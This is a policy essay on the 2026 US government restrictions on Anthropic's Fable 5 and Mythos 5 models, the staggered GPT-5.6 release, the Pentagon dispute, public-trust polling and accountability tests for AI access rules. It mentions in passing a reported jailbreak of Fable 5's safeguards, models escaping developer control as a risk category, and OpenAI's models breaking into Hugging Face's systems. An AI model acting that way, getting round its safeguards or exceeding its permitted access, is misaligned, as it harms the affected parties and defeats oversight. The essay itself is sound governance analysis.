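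The rule is also hard to apply because many people reach Claude through another company's tools. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that companies might have to control requests from foreign staff, contractors and affiliates even when the requests reached the model indirectly, such as through an automated agent.

On 26 June Lutnick partly replaced the nationality rule. In a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex and to "their foreign national employees". Americans at unlisted companies still couldn't use the model. Albergotti and Smith reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) that the list covered more than 100 US institutions,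 including major companies and government agencies. DW noted that the administration hadn't revealed how it vetted them. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, while Fable 5 stayed offline. Officials could vet Mythos 5's users one organisation at a time, but anyone could buy Fable 5, so its return depended on what was in effect a check of its safeguards.

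Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. He said Anthropic had committed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic listed more specific commitments, promising officials early access to new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and a large share of computing power for government testing and research. It also wrote that day that it was still coordinating with the government to restore its other Glasswing partners' access to Mythos 5, so officials still had a say as the formal controls ended.

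Lutnick can reimpose the controls if "circumstances change" or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, pointed out that Lutnick's letter contains no criteria for reimposing them and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The letter also did nothing for customers whose businesses had lost the model without warning.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

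OpenAI showed the government its plans and the abilities of its GPT-5.6 models before launching them. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released the models only to a small group of partners at the government's request. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, had raised concerns, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026). Delaying the wider release was meant to give intelligence agencies time to look for threats. TechSpot said it was unclear what criteria officials used to approve customers.

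CAISI then tested the models further. OpenAI sent technical experts to stay in Washington and answer questions, a source told Axios (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). OpenAI released the models to everyone on 9 July, though the White House denied having cleared them. OpenAI's Sam Altman didn't object to extensive testing, but he wrote in a post quoted by DW, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

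| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When officials stepped in | Three days after public release | Three days after release to vetted partners | Before release |
| What they used | An order | An order | A request |
| Customers during the restriction | None | None for two weeks, then those on the government's list | A small group of partners |
| Full return or release | 1 July | 1 July | 9 July |
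| Known technical change | A new classifier | None | None |

The official who told Axios about the Mythos bar in June added that any model at that level or above would have to go through the administration. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, as competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of writing exploits. Although nobody had published the official's rule, the request to OpenAI fits it and suggests that the government wasn't only interested in restraining Anthropic.

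The two companies still fared very differently. OpenAI agreed to wait and kept a few customers throughout. Anthropic had already launched, refused to withdraw the model, and lost every customer for it. A recall does more damage than a delay because people have already started to rely on the product. If Anthropic's sources are right, it had also kept officials informed before launching, which gave it little protection. Other developers will probably conclude that they should wait for clear approval. Kessler encouraged that conclusion at the July hearing, when he said companies now knew his office had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the executive order's process.

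Officials acted on Amazon's report in less than a day and took 18 days to lift the controls. Acting that fast would have been right if someone had been spreading a jailbreak that unlocked everything Mythos could do. For a narrow jailbreak, officials could have given Anthropic a few days to respond while CAISI checked the report. The later reviews were fairly quick by government standards. GPT-5.6 went from limited preview to general release in 13 days. But Mythos 5's users lost at least two weeks of their head start.

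### The Pentagon's blacklist

The government and Anthropic were already in court over a separate dispute, which made it harder to believe that officials had judged Fable 5 purely on its merits. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes it. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

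On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise he would label it a *supply chain risk*, meaning a supplier whose products might endanger national security, or possibly use an emergency law to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. Hegseth then applied the label and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, and Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products.

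Hegseth mainly argued that the military should decide how to use what it buys, as long as the use is lawful, and that a supplier shouldn't have "veto power". This is a good reason to choose another supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help the department switch. In court, the company objected to the penalties that went beyond a change of supplier.

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. On 27 August the California judge ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no proper chance to respond first. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude on military systems. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Its remaining justification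 was that officials didn't trust a company that had been "increasingly hostile" in the press.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the majority found "ample support" for the department's position. The majority accepted that continuing to build Claude into military systems posed a risk covered by that law. In April a panel of the same court had refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. According to MeriTalk, the panel weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing how the military gets vital AI during a war.

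Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. The Washington decision supports keeping Claude out of military systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The California judge rejected the much wider ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. The government was likely to appeal in California, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

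The California ruling is good evidence that Trump and Hegseth retaliated against Anthropic in February and March. It is weaker evidence of retaliation in June, when a different department acted after a warning from one of Anthropic's own investors. The administration also restricted OpenAI, and it lifted the controls on Anthropic within three weeks. Retaliation is therefore unlikely to explain everything, though the earlier quarrel may help explain why officials moved from phone calls to a worldwide order within hours.

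### Questions that outsiders can't answer

On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked who had tested the models, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and whether the department had judged every developer's models by the same standard. They also asked when officials had first raised concerns with Anthropic, what would persuade officials to restore access, and who would decide. They offered to hear the answers in a classified meeting.

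Outsiders can answer few of these questions from the public record. Most of what they know about Amazon's findings comes from Anthropic, as does the account of CAISI's verdict on the safeguards. The exact terms of Anthropic's commitments are also secret, so its customers can't tell what might get the model withdrawn again. Officials haven't published evidence in either the Anthropic or the OpenAI case that they found a serious danger the developer's own testers had missed.

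Officials may have had a good reason for the order but been unable to make that reason public. If intelligence agencies knew that a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos, saying so might have shown the group how the agencies found out. But officials would have had just as much reason to keep quiet if they had overreacted to a weak report.

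## Whom the public trusts to decide, and whether that should count

Officials and developers sometimes have good reasons to keep their decisions about access secret, and everyone else then has to decide whether to accept those decisions on trust. Polls from 2025 and 2026 suggest that most Americans don't trust AI companies enough to do that. Most also want the government to do more, though many doubt the people now running it.

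### Companies, officials and experts

Most American voters don't trust the leaders of AI companies to decide in society's best interests, according to Will Johnson (2026) in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*. Millman (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, found this distrust among both Democrats and Republicans in a University of Southern California survey.

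*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported on a September 2026 survey by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. About eight in ten American adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half felt the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). But 67% disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reported that in a Reuters/Ipsos poll the next month, most voters wanted new regulations and thought neither the administration nor Congress took the risks seriously enough.

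Testing is popular too. *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a July survey that found strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and for a government-designed test of developers. In October, *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported similar support in those two states, which usually vote Republican. This support doesn't settle who should do the testing, because a voter who wants it could accept any of three bills now before Congress. Two would rely on independent organisations, and the third would put government evaluators inside the companies (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

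Gallup asked about this more directly in spring 2025, in a poll of more than 3,000 American adults. Of those polled, 72% wanted independent experts to run safety tests, 48% wanted the government to, and 37% wanted the companies to (people could choose more than one). The poll is better evidence about gatekeepers than most of the newer ones, but Gallup conducted it a year before any developer had a model like Mythos, and before the White House had begun to influence who got one.

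People abroad trust the American government less than their own to regulate AI. In early 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55% trusted their own government, 53% the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. The American figure matters because American officials and companies decide whether a hospital in Kenya or Canada can use the strongest models. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 people for a report published in March 2025, and 88% thought it important for government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. This power to withdraw a product is easier to support than a requirement for approval before every release.

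The newest American poll is from "2028: The AI Election", a December 2026 series in Transformer, a publication on AI policy. Its main finding was that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. A slowdown would limit what developers build, whereas an access rule limits who can use what they have already built. A voter could support a slowdown but oppose access rules, for example because she thinks a model safe enough for a bank should be safe enough for her.

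None of these questions is about who should be allowed to use a restricted model. *New Polling*, from the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, came a little closer. It found that 69% of voters in closely contested House districts gave priority to keeping AI out of the hands of enemies. That result doesn't help much in deciding who gets access, because almost nobody wants to arm an enemy, and the hard cases are people like the rural hospital's security team or the independent researcher abroad.

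### How wording and party change the answer

Far more voters say AI is important when a pollster raises it than name it unprompted as their top issue. Harbath, in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, reported that 81% thought it essential or important for the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan on AI regulation and jobs. But when the New York Times and Siena let voters name any issue in October, fewer than 0.5% gave AI or data centres as the most important one for their vote, according to *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

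Disapproval of Trump's AI policy also varies between polls. It was 67% in the AP-NORC poll but 52% in *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September with a margin of error of 4 points. In the second poll, 29% said they weren't sure. The polls sampled different groups, but many who disapproved in the AP-NORC poll probably had no firm view and would have said so if the question had made that easy. The second poll also gives results by party.

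| | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put safety ahead of innovation | 76% | 80% | 73% | 77% |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | 19% | 4% | 40% | 15% |
| Disapprove of it | 52% | 86% | 18% | 50% |
| Not sure about it | 29% | 10% | 42% | 36% |
| Think Trump puts innovation ahead of safety | 55% | 63% | 42% | 60% |

Democrats and Republicans want nearly the same thing from AI policy but disagree sharply about whether this president is providing it. If a pollster asked whether "the government" should choose who gets Mythos, many people would probably answer with the current president in mind, so the result could reverse after an election even if officials kept the same rules.

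The agreement on safety may not last either. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the front-runners for 2028 have already drawn clear dividing lines on AI. Voters often adopt their party's position once it has one. Pollsters disagree on whether either party is ahead on the issue. In September, few adults told AP-NORC that either party had an advantage, while Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant one.

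Polls commissioned to make a point need more caution. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that voters of both parties agreed that the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI. The sample of 1,502 registered voters was a good size, but billionaires are an easy option to reject, and a question that also offered independent experts or an elected Congress would have been more useful. The poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, who had just lost a race for Congress in which the AI industry spent money against him. During that race, campaign groups for and against stricter AI rules each gave Transformer a poll of the same primary, and the results were starkly different (Transformer, *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*).

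Some "trust in AI" polls measure trust in the information AI provides, rather than in whoever decides who may use it. In a March 2026 poll, 76% of Americans said they could trust information from AI hardly ever or only some of the time (Quinnipiac University, 2026). Someone might give that answer because chatbots make mistakes and still think that Anthropic vets security firms well.

### The argument for counting public trust

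A patient in the rural hospital who has never used an AI model could still be harmed if a gatekeeper gives an attacker access or denies it to the hospital's security team. She hasn't agreed to either risk, so it seems fair for her to have a say.

She doesn't know who the applicants are, so she can't use that say to judge them, and she probably couldn't interpret a jailbreak test either. She can judge, at least roughly, whether the gatekeeper follows a fair procedure, so she has to place her trust in the gatekeeper and its procedure.

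This argument supports giving her a say, but it doesn't show that she should have a veto. Every large hospital, bank and power company creates risks for people who never agreed to them, and society couldn't function if each person could refuse. The argument also doesn't show whose trust should count. An attack using an American model could hit a hospital in Toronto as easily as one in Ohio, but American polls and elections leave Canadians out.

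The difference between trusting a gatekeeper and trusting its procedure also matters when leadership changes. Someone who trusts the gatekeeper because she likes the current president or a company's founder has little reason to keep trusting it under a new leader, but if she trusts the procedure, her reason still holds. The party figures above suggest that many Americans' views of government AI policy depend on who is in office.

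### O'Neill on trust and trustworthiness

The British philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 BBC lectures, *A Question of Trust*, and in a 2013 talk that we should aim for more trust in the trustworthy and less in the untrustworthy. Someone who trusts a fraudster, for example, isn't better off for trusting more. O'Neill thinks it is a mistake to treat more trust as the goal, as people who want a gatekeeper to be trusted often do.

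O'Neill also thinks trust has to be about something in particular. She said she might trust a schoolteacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus. We judge whether someone is trustworthy in a given task by looking for competence, honesty and reliability. By that standard, YouGov's 2026 question "How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies" is hard to answer well, because it doesn't specify a task. A developer might be excellent at testing its own filters but a poor choice to decide which of its competitors gets a better model.

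Her point changes what a gatekeeper can learn from the polls. Low trust in AI company leaders may be a problem for the companies to fix, or a sensible response to people who earn money from the models they approve. A gatekeeper can't tell which from the percentage alone. If it raised its own rating through advertising, it would make things worse, because more people would rely on it with no better reason to.

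O'Neill also doubts that publishing more information is enough. People need evidence they can use, and a long technical report is little help to someone who can't follow it. She suggests that institutions can offer better evidence by making themselves vulnerable to the people who rely on them, as a shop does when it accepts returns. A gatekeeper could do something similar by letting an outsider overturn its refusals. It would then lose something when it was wrong, and even people who know nothing about hacking could see that.

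### Competence and consent

One objection to counting public trust is that popularity is no evidence of competence. Patients may love a surgeon whose results are bad, and most voters pay far less attention to AI than patients do to surgery. In Gold's account of the Bores poll, AI came last among 13 issues that voters said they cared about.

A gatekeeper that wanted to be popular might also choose the wrong rule. Nationality is a poor guide to what a user will do, as the June order showed, but barring foreigners could win support because it looks like a way to keep AI from enemies. A rule based on security practices and past conduct would be better but harder to explain to voters.

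The usual reply is that a gatekeeper without public consent won't last, because voters will back politicians who promise to replace it, customers will look for ways around it, and good staff will leave. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, makes a broader version of this case in *Special Edition* (Lehane, 2026). He compares the coming election with that of 1932, when industrialisation had left millions of Americans feeling powerless, and calls for a new social contract for AI. OpenAI would gain from a settlement that the public accepted, since a company planning years of investment wants stable rules. That is a reason to read his essay carefully, though the comparison could still be right.

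So far the evidence for this reply is mixed. Congress now has three serious bills that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, though none is law. Hashim and colleagues see the bills as a sign that politicians have moved from vague concern to detailed rules. But the White House kept its review framework secret through the autumn while most adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and developers kept choosing their own users despite widespread distrust of the companies' leaders. An unpopular gatekeeper can survive for a long time when fewer than one voter in 200 ranks AI as the top issue. Using a product also doesn't mean consenting to how its maker runs it. The share of Americans who have never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27% in the year to March 2026, while trust in what the tools produce hardly changed.

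The reply also proves less than its supporters want. Consent might make a gatekeeper last, but a bad gatekeeper can last too.

The objection is strongest on factual questions. A gatekeeper should ignore a poll on whether a filter stops a jailbreak, because public belief has no effect on whether it does. The objection is weaker when the gatekeeper is choosing between kinds of error. In the invented vetting example, a developer refused about 55 honest people for each attacker it stopped. Experts can estimate that ratio, but whether it's acceptable depends partly on how much weight to give a lost job, a hospital's unpatched software or a small chance of a catastrophe. Security experts have no special authority on those weights, and the people the errors would harm have a good claim to be heard.

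### Asking people who have had time to think

A telephone or web poll is a bad way to learn the public's views on this question, because most people have never thought about it. *Americans on AI, in their own words* (Slingshot Strategies, 2026) went further than most polls by recording 1,087 adults as they answered open questions aloud in March and April. Respondents could answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list, but they still received no new information.

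A *deliberative exercise*, such as a citizens' jury or assembly, brings together ordinary people, usually chosen at random to resemble the wider population. They hear from and question experts, discuss the problem in small groups and then give their conclusions. Several of these exercises have been about AI.

In 2019, a health research centre in Manchester and the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, recruited two juries of 18 people and gave each five days. The jurors had to choose between AI systems that were more accurate and systems that could explain their decisions. For diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients, they mostly preferred accuracy. For screening job applicants and dealing with minor offenders, they cared at least as much about explanations. The juries weren't about access to AI tools, but a decision on an application for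 access is closer to the second group, because the gatekeeper is judging a person who may want to challenge the result. By the jurors' reasoning, a rejected applicant should probably get reasons even if giving them makes the vetting slightly less accurate.

AI companies have sponsored larger exercises. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot's behaviour. Participants cast more than 38,000 votes online, and the rules they favoured overlapped by roughly half with Anthropic's own. Anthropic then trained a test model on the public's version. That year Meta also worked with Stanford University on a forum of 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, who discussed chatbots in small groups and put questions to experts. Most thought it acceptable for a chatbot to seem human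 and to draw on a user's past conversations, provided the user knew.

These exercises show that large groups can reach usable conclusions about AI and, in Anthropic's case, that a developer can act on them. But the companies chose the subject, and neither asked participants whether a company should decide who gets its strongest model. A company can sincerely consult the public on how its chatbot should behave and still keep more important decisions for itself.

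Connected by Data, a British campaign group, brought 11 members of the public together as the People's Panel on AI around the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. They attended events, met experts and recommended a global body to govern AI, with citizens among its members, and a British system that put citizens at the centre of decisions. Eleven people can't represent a country, and people who have just spent several days being consulted may favour more consultation, but they were asked a much more open question, about power over AI and not only about how a chatbot should behave.

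Organisers of a jury on access could ask harder questions. They could present the cases of the hospital, the researcher and the dishonest contractor, along with estimates of how often vetting fails, and ask how many honest applicants a gatekeeper may turn away in order to stop one attacker. They could also ask whether the answer changes for biology, or for applicants from allied countries. Recruiting and preparing a jury can take months, so it would be too slow to decide on each release, but it could help set a rule for a gatekeeper to apply for a year or two.

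The jurors would still need to know how dangerous the models are, and some of the evidence on this is classified. Officials could give them a summary, but the jurors would then have to trust the officials who wrote it.

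## How access decisions can be made answerable to the public

A citizens' jury can help write an access rule, but someone else then applies it. Mark Bovens's 2007 paper on the European Union, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, offers a way to check whether whoever applies the rule is accountable to anyone. Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, complained that accountability had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He defined it narrowly, as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

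The forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. Consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as having to defend a bad decision on television. The forum doesn't have to impose them itself. Many audit offices, for example, can only expose waste, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. But Bovens insists that some consequence must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information.

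Transparency alone doesn't meet this definition of accountability. Anthropic publishes long technical reports on its models, but ordinary readers can't make the company answer questions about them. Voluntary briefings don't meet it either, because whoever gives them can stop when the questions become awkward. Citizens' juries don't qualify because they advise before a decision, while accountability mostly concerns what the gatekeeper has already done.

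In June, four members of Congress sent Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick a letter with precise questions, but four members acting alone can't compel an answer. A congressional committee can compel one by issuing a subpoena, a legally binding demand for documents or testimony. Democrats take control of Congress in January, and Hashim and colleagues expect many more hearings and subpoenas in a scandal over the chipmaker Nvidia. Committees could use the same powers to ask how officials choose who gets access to a model.

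### Seven tests for an access rule

Bovens's definition leads to some practical tests. The first is whether the criteria are published, because nobody can judge a decision without knowing the rule behind it. The next is whether written reasons explain how the rule applies to the case. An applicant who is told that her security certificate is missing can fix the problem or dispute it, but she can do neither if the refusal says only "we are unable to approve your request."

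Reasons for refusing access can be short and inexpensive to provide. American lenders handle far more applications than any AI developer's vetting programme and use risk scores that they would rather keep private, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires them to give a rejected borrower the specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. A lender can meet this requirement with a line such as "unable to verify employment".

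An appeal has to go to someone who didn't make the first decision and can reverse it. Anthropic allows a second attempt, but this does little for an applicant who thinks the company misread its own rule, because the same company judges her again.

All three tests depend on someone knowing about a refusal and complaining, but many problems never lead to a complaint. An applicant who was admitted won't object to favouritism, and a company that wasn't invited may not know that others were. Regular reports on admissions and refusals help reveal these problems, especially if they break the totals down by country and type of organisation. If a report showed that a developer approved 90% of its existing customers and 60% of everyone else, outsiders would know to ask about the difference. It wouldn't prove favouritism, because the existing customers might have better security.

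An independent auditor can go further and read the files. If a developer mishandled 5% of its refusals, an auditor who read 59 refusals at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake (1 − 0.95^59). Random checks are much worse at finding rare favours. If one of 1,000 decisions were corrupt, a random sample of 59 would have only a 5.9% chance of including it. The auditor should therefore read every file on sensitive groups, such as political organisations and the gatekeeper's competitors.

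The last two tests, conflict-of-interest rules and an expiry date, aren't part of Bovens's definition, but the other tests work badly without them. A gatekeeper with a stake in the outcome can write plausible reasons for whatever suits it, so it is safer to keep anyone with a stake out of the decision. An expiry date makes whoever wants to keep a restriction justify it again, even if nobody has the money or nerve to challenge it. Access rules also go out of date quickly as open models catch up.

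### How the gatekeepers do

The table applies the tests to the two developers' vetting programmes and to the White House process, including the June controls on Anthropic.

| Test | Anthropic and OpenAI | White House |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Anthropic lists documents and controls for each tier; OpenAI names general factors | The executive order is public; the framework and hacking threshold are not |
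| Written reasons | No known duty to give them | The June letter named a risk, but officials published no evidence |
| Appeal | Anthropic accepts a new application after seven days | None in the order or in the letter lifting the June controls |
| Independent audit | Outsiders test the models; no known audit of admissions | None known |
| Reports on admissions | Totals and some names; no known figures on refusals | A rough total for the June list; no known figures on refusals |
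| Conflicts of interest | No known rule for applicants that compete with the developer | General ethics laws, with exemptions for the president |
| Expiry date | None known | 30 days for the government's early access; none known for the June controls |

Anthropic does best on criteria because it has published a list, which a journalist who hears of a strange refusal can compare with the decision. Officials have given applicants for their partner list no similar criteria. The two columns are alike on most other rows. The developers may have careful internal procedures for conflicts and complaints, but these don't make them answerable to anyone else if outsiders have no part in them.

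Lawmakers could reasonably require reasons and an appeal for refusals only when a developer withholds the capability from the public. A developer could object that other private companies don't have to explain to an auditor why they turned a customer away. That objection is fair for everyday tools with many substitutes, but it is less convincing for the highest tiers, where a couple of companies sell an ability that applicants may not find elsewhere, and where a refusal can leave a hospital exposed or help a rival win a contract.

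The work of reviewing appeals seems manageable. In the earlier invented example of 100,000 applicants, vetting refused 4,995 honest people. If all of them appealed and a reviewer spent two hours on each case, the work would take about 10,000 hours, or five or six people for a year. But refused attackers could appeal too, so reviewers would need better evidence than the first check used, such as a call to the applicant's employer.

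### One party gets the model first

Adam Conner's August article for the Center for American Progress contains a useful hypothetical for trying out the tests. The administration could secretly decide that the Republican National Committee is a trusted partner and the Democratic National Committee is not, which would give Republicans but not Democrats the latest model before Election Day. Conner didn't claim that this had happened.

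The Democratic and Republican committees would each have a decent case for access. Russian military intelligence broke into the Democratic committee's computers in 2016, and both parties have good reason to search their own systems for flaws. If officials admitted only the Republican committee, they could give a true and sensible reason for admitting it, but leaving out the Democratic one would be an abuse.

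If the government published criteria that covered only utilities, hospitals and banks, admitting either party's committee would be an obvious breach. A vaguer rule, such as "organisations important to national security", would let officials admit only one committee without visibly breaking it. Written reasons would help in that case, because the Democrats could compare the grounds for their refusal with the rule. But they would get reasons only if they had applied, and the government has published no way to apply.

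An appeal would have to be fast. If the reviewer took two months and the election was six weeks away, the Democrats could win their case too late for it to help them. The reviewer would need the power to immediately give both committees access, or suspend both, until she decided.

Reports and audits suit a secret list better than remedies that depend on a victim knowing about it. A quarterly report might come out after the vote, but the prospect of it could still deter officials. An auditor who saw each admission within a few days could catch the problem in time if she could take it to someone with the power to act. That person would have to be outside the White House, because officials there made the list.

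Conflict-of-interest rules could prevent the decision by barring political appointees from handling applications from political parties. The Hatch Act already forbids most federal employees to use their official authority to affect an election, so an official who favoured one committee for that purpose would probably break it. But the act doesn't cover the president, and nobody can enforce it without seeing the list. In Conner's other hypothetical, the president holds back a company's model but lets a competitor, in which he or his family has invested, release its own. The criminal law on financial conflicts wouldn't prevent this, because it exempts the president, although it does bind Lutnick.

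An expiry date would do the least. Early access is temporary anyway, and a few weeks may be all that a campaign needs.

A developer could also favour a political party. Federal law bans corporate gifts to the national committees' campaign funds, but a developer that sold its model to one committee at the normal price and refused to sell to the other arguably wouldn't be making a gift. The Hatch Act wouldn't apply to the developer either. People worried about Conner's example should want most of the same tests for Anthropic and OpenAI.

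### Three bills in Congress

By early December members of Congress had put forward three substantial proposals on frontier AI. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Representative Lori Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act, which she had introduced in July with the Republican Jay Obernolte. The third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican. They had released an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

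All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues describe these differences.

| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the model | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Federal safety standards | Developers need approval | No binding standards | Developers must meet government standards |
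| Control over release | No release without approval | Government can block a dangerous model | Tests before internal or public use; the Commerce Secretary can block |

MONITOR would create a true licence. Hashim and colleagues write that it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Formalising the practice could make officials more answerable if the law set criteria and deadlines. But an official could still stall an application to help the applicant's rival. Letting the release go ahead after a deadline, unless officials object in writing, would remove much of that power.

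The FRONTIER Act relies more on disclosure. According to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, it began as the core of a 269-page draft. The July version requires large developers to have their compliance independently audited every year and to publish a redacted report. Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists the new regulator, the US Attorney General and the attorneys general of states that opt in among the recipients. Several authorities would therefore see the report, and they could be led by different political parties. Without binding standards, though, an auditor can check whether a developer kept its promises but has less basis for judging those promises too weak.

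The SAFE AI Act has stricter standards than the other two, and it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which the other two don't emphasise. If a developer's models broke into a company's systems, as OpenAI's did to Hugging Face, the company would have a clearer claim in court. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argued about a similar plan that liability for severe harm gives the other duties consequences, but that the hardest part is turning this principle into a workable standard. Such liability would not help a hospital whose application a developer wrongly refused.

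Hashim and colleagues argue that timing is the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures, including most of the system meant to guide that power, would start 18 months later. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, those measures would begin in September 2028, two months before a presidential election.

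Anthropic's own draft bill would limit officials much more. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft would also override some state laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

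Anthropic understandably wants a high threshold after what happened in June. If its account of the jailbreak is right, the order would almost certainly have failed this test. But the test would also stop officials from acting on good evidence of a serious danger that wasn't yet imminent. Requiring reasons, a quick hearing and an expiry date would protect developers from arbitrary orders while blocking fewer justified ones. Conner would also let Congress override a restriction, whatever law officials had used to impose it.

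### Courts, and the missing rules on users

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a company harmed by an American regulator's decision can generally ask a judge to set it aside as unlawful or arbitrary, unless another law prevents this. The act would cover a new regulator in the Commerce Department by default, so its decisions would be open to court review under all three bills unless Congress wrote in an exemption. Congress did exempt most decisions under the export control law that Lutnick used in June, though companies can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or goes beyond what the law allows. A developer would therefore probably be better protected under any of the bills than it was in June, as long as officials couldn't go back to using export controls.

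A user denied access would gain much less. In their comparison of the bills, Hashim and colleagues mention no rules for choosing who gets a restricted model. All three bills mainly govern the model and its developer. The July version of FRONTIER would make developers publish each new model's intended uses and restrictions, so the public would learn that a restriction existed but not who had been given access despite it. SAFE would affect one group of users, the developer's own staff, because evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally.

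The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) also shows that these bills address a very different problem from favouritism. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An unfair list of partners falls far below that threshold.

Yet a regulator with the power to refuse a release may end up choosing users as well. It could offer to approve a model only for a hundred named organisations, much as Lutnick did with Mythos 5, and a developer facing a complete ban would probably accept. Congress could pass a short clause requiring published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal for any official condition on who may use a model. This wouldn't cover lists that developers draw up on their own, which would need separate rules.

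### Outside auditors by 31 December

The newest promise of outside scrutiny is a White House accord that Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company would have controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee all of this. The accord created no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

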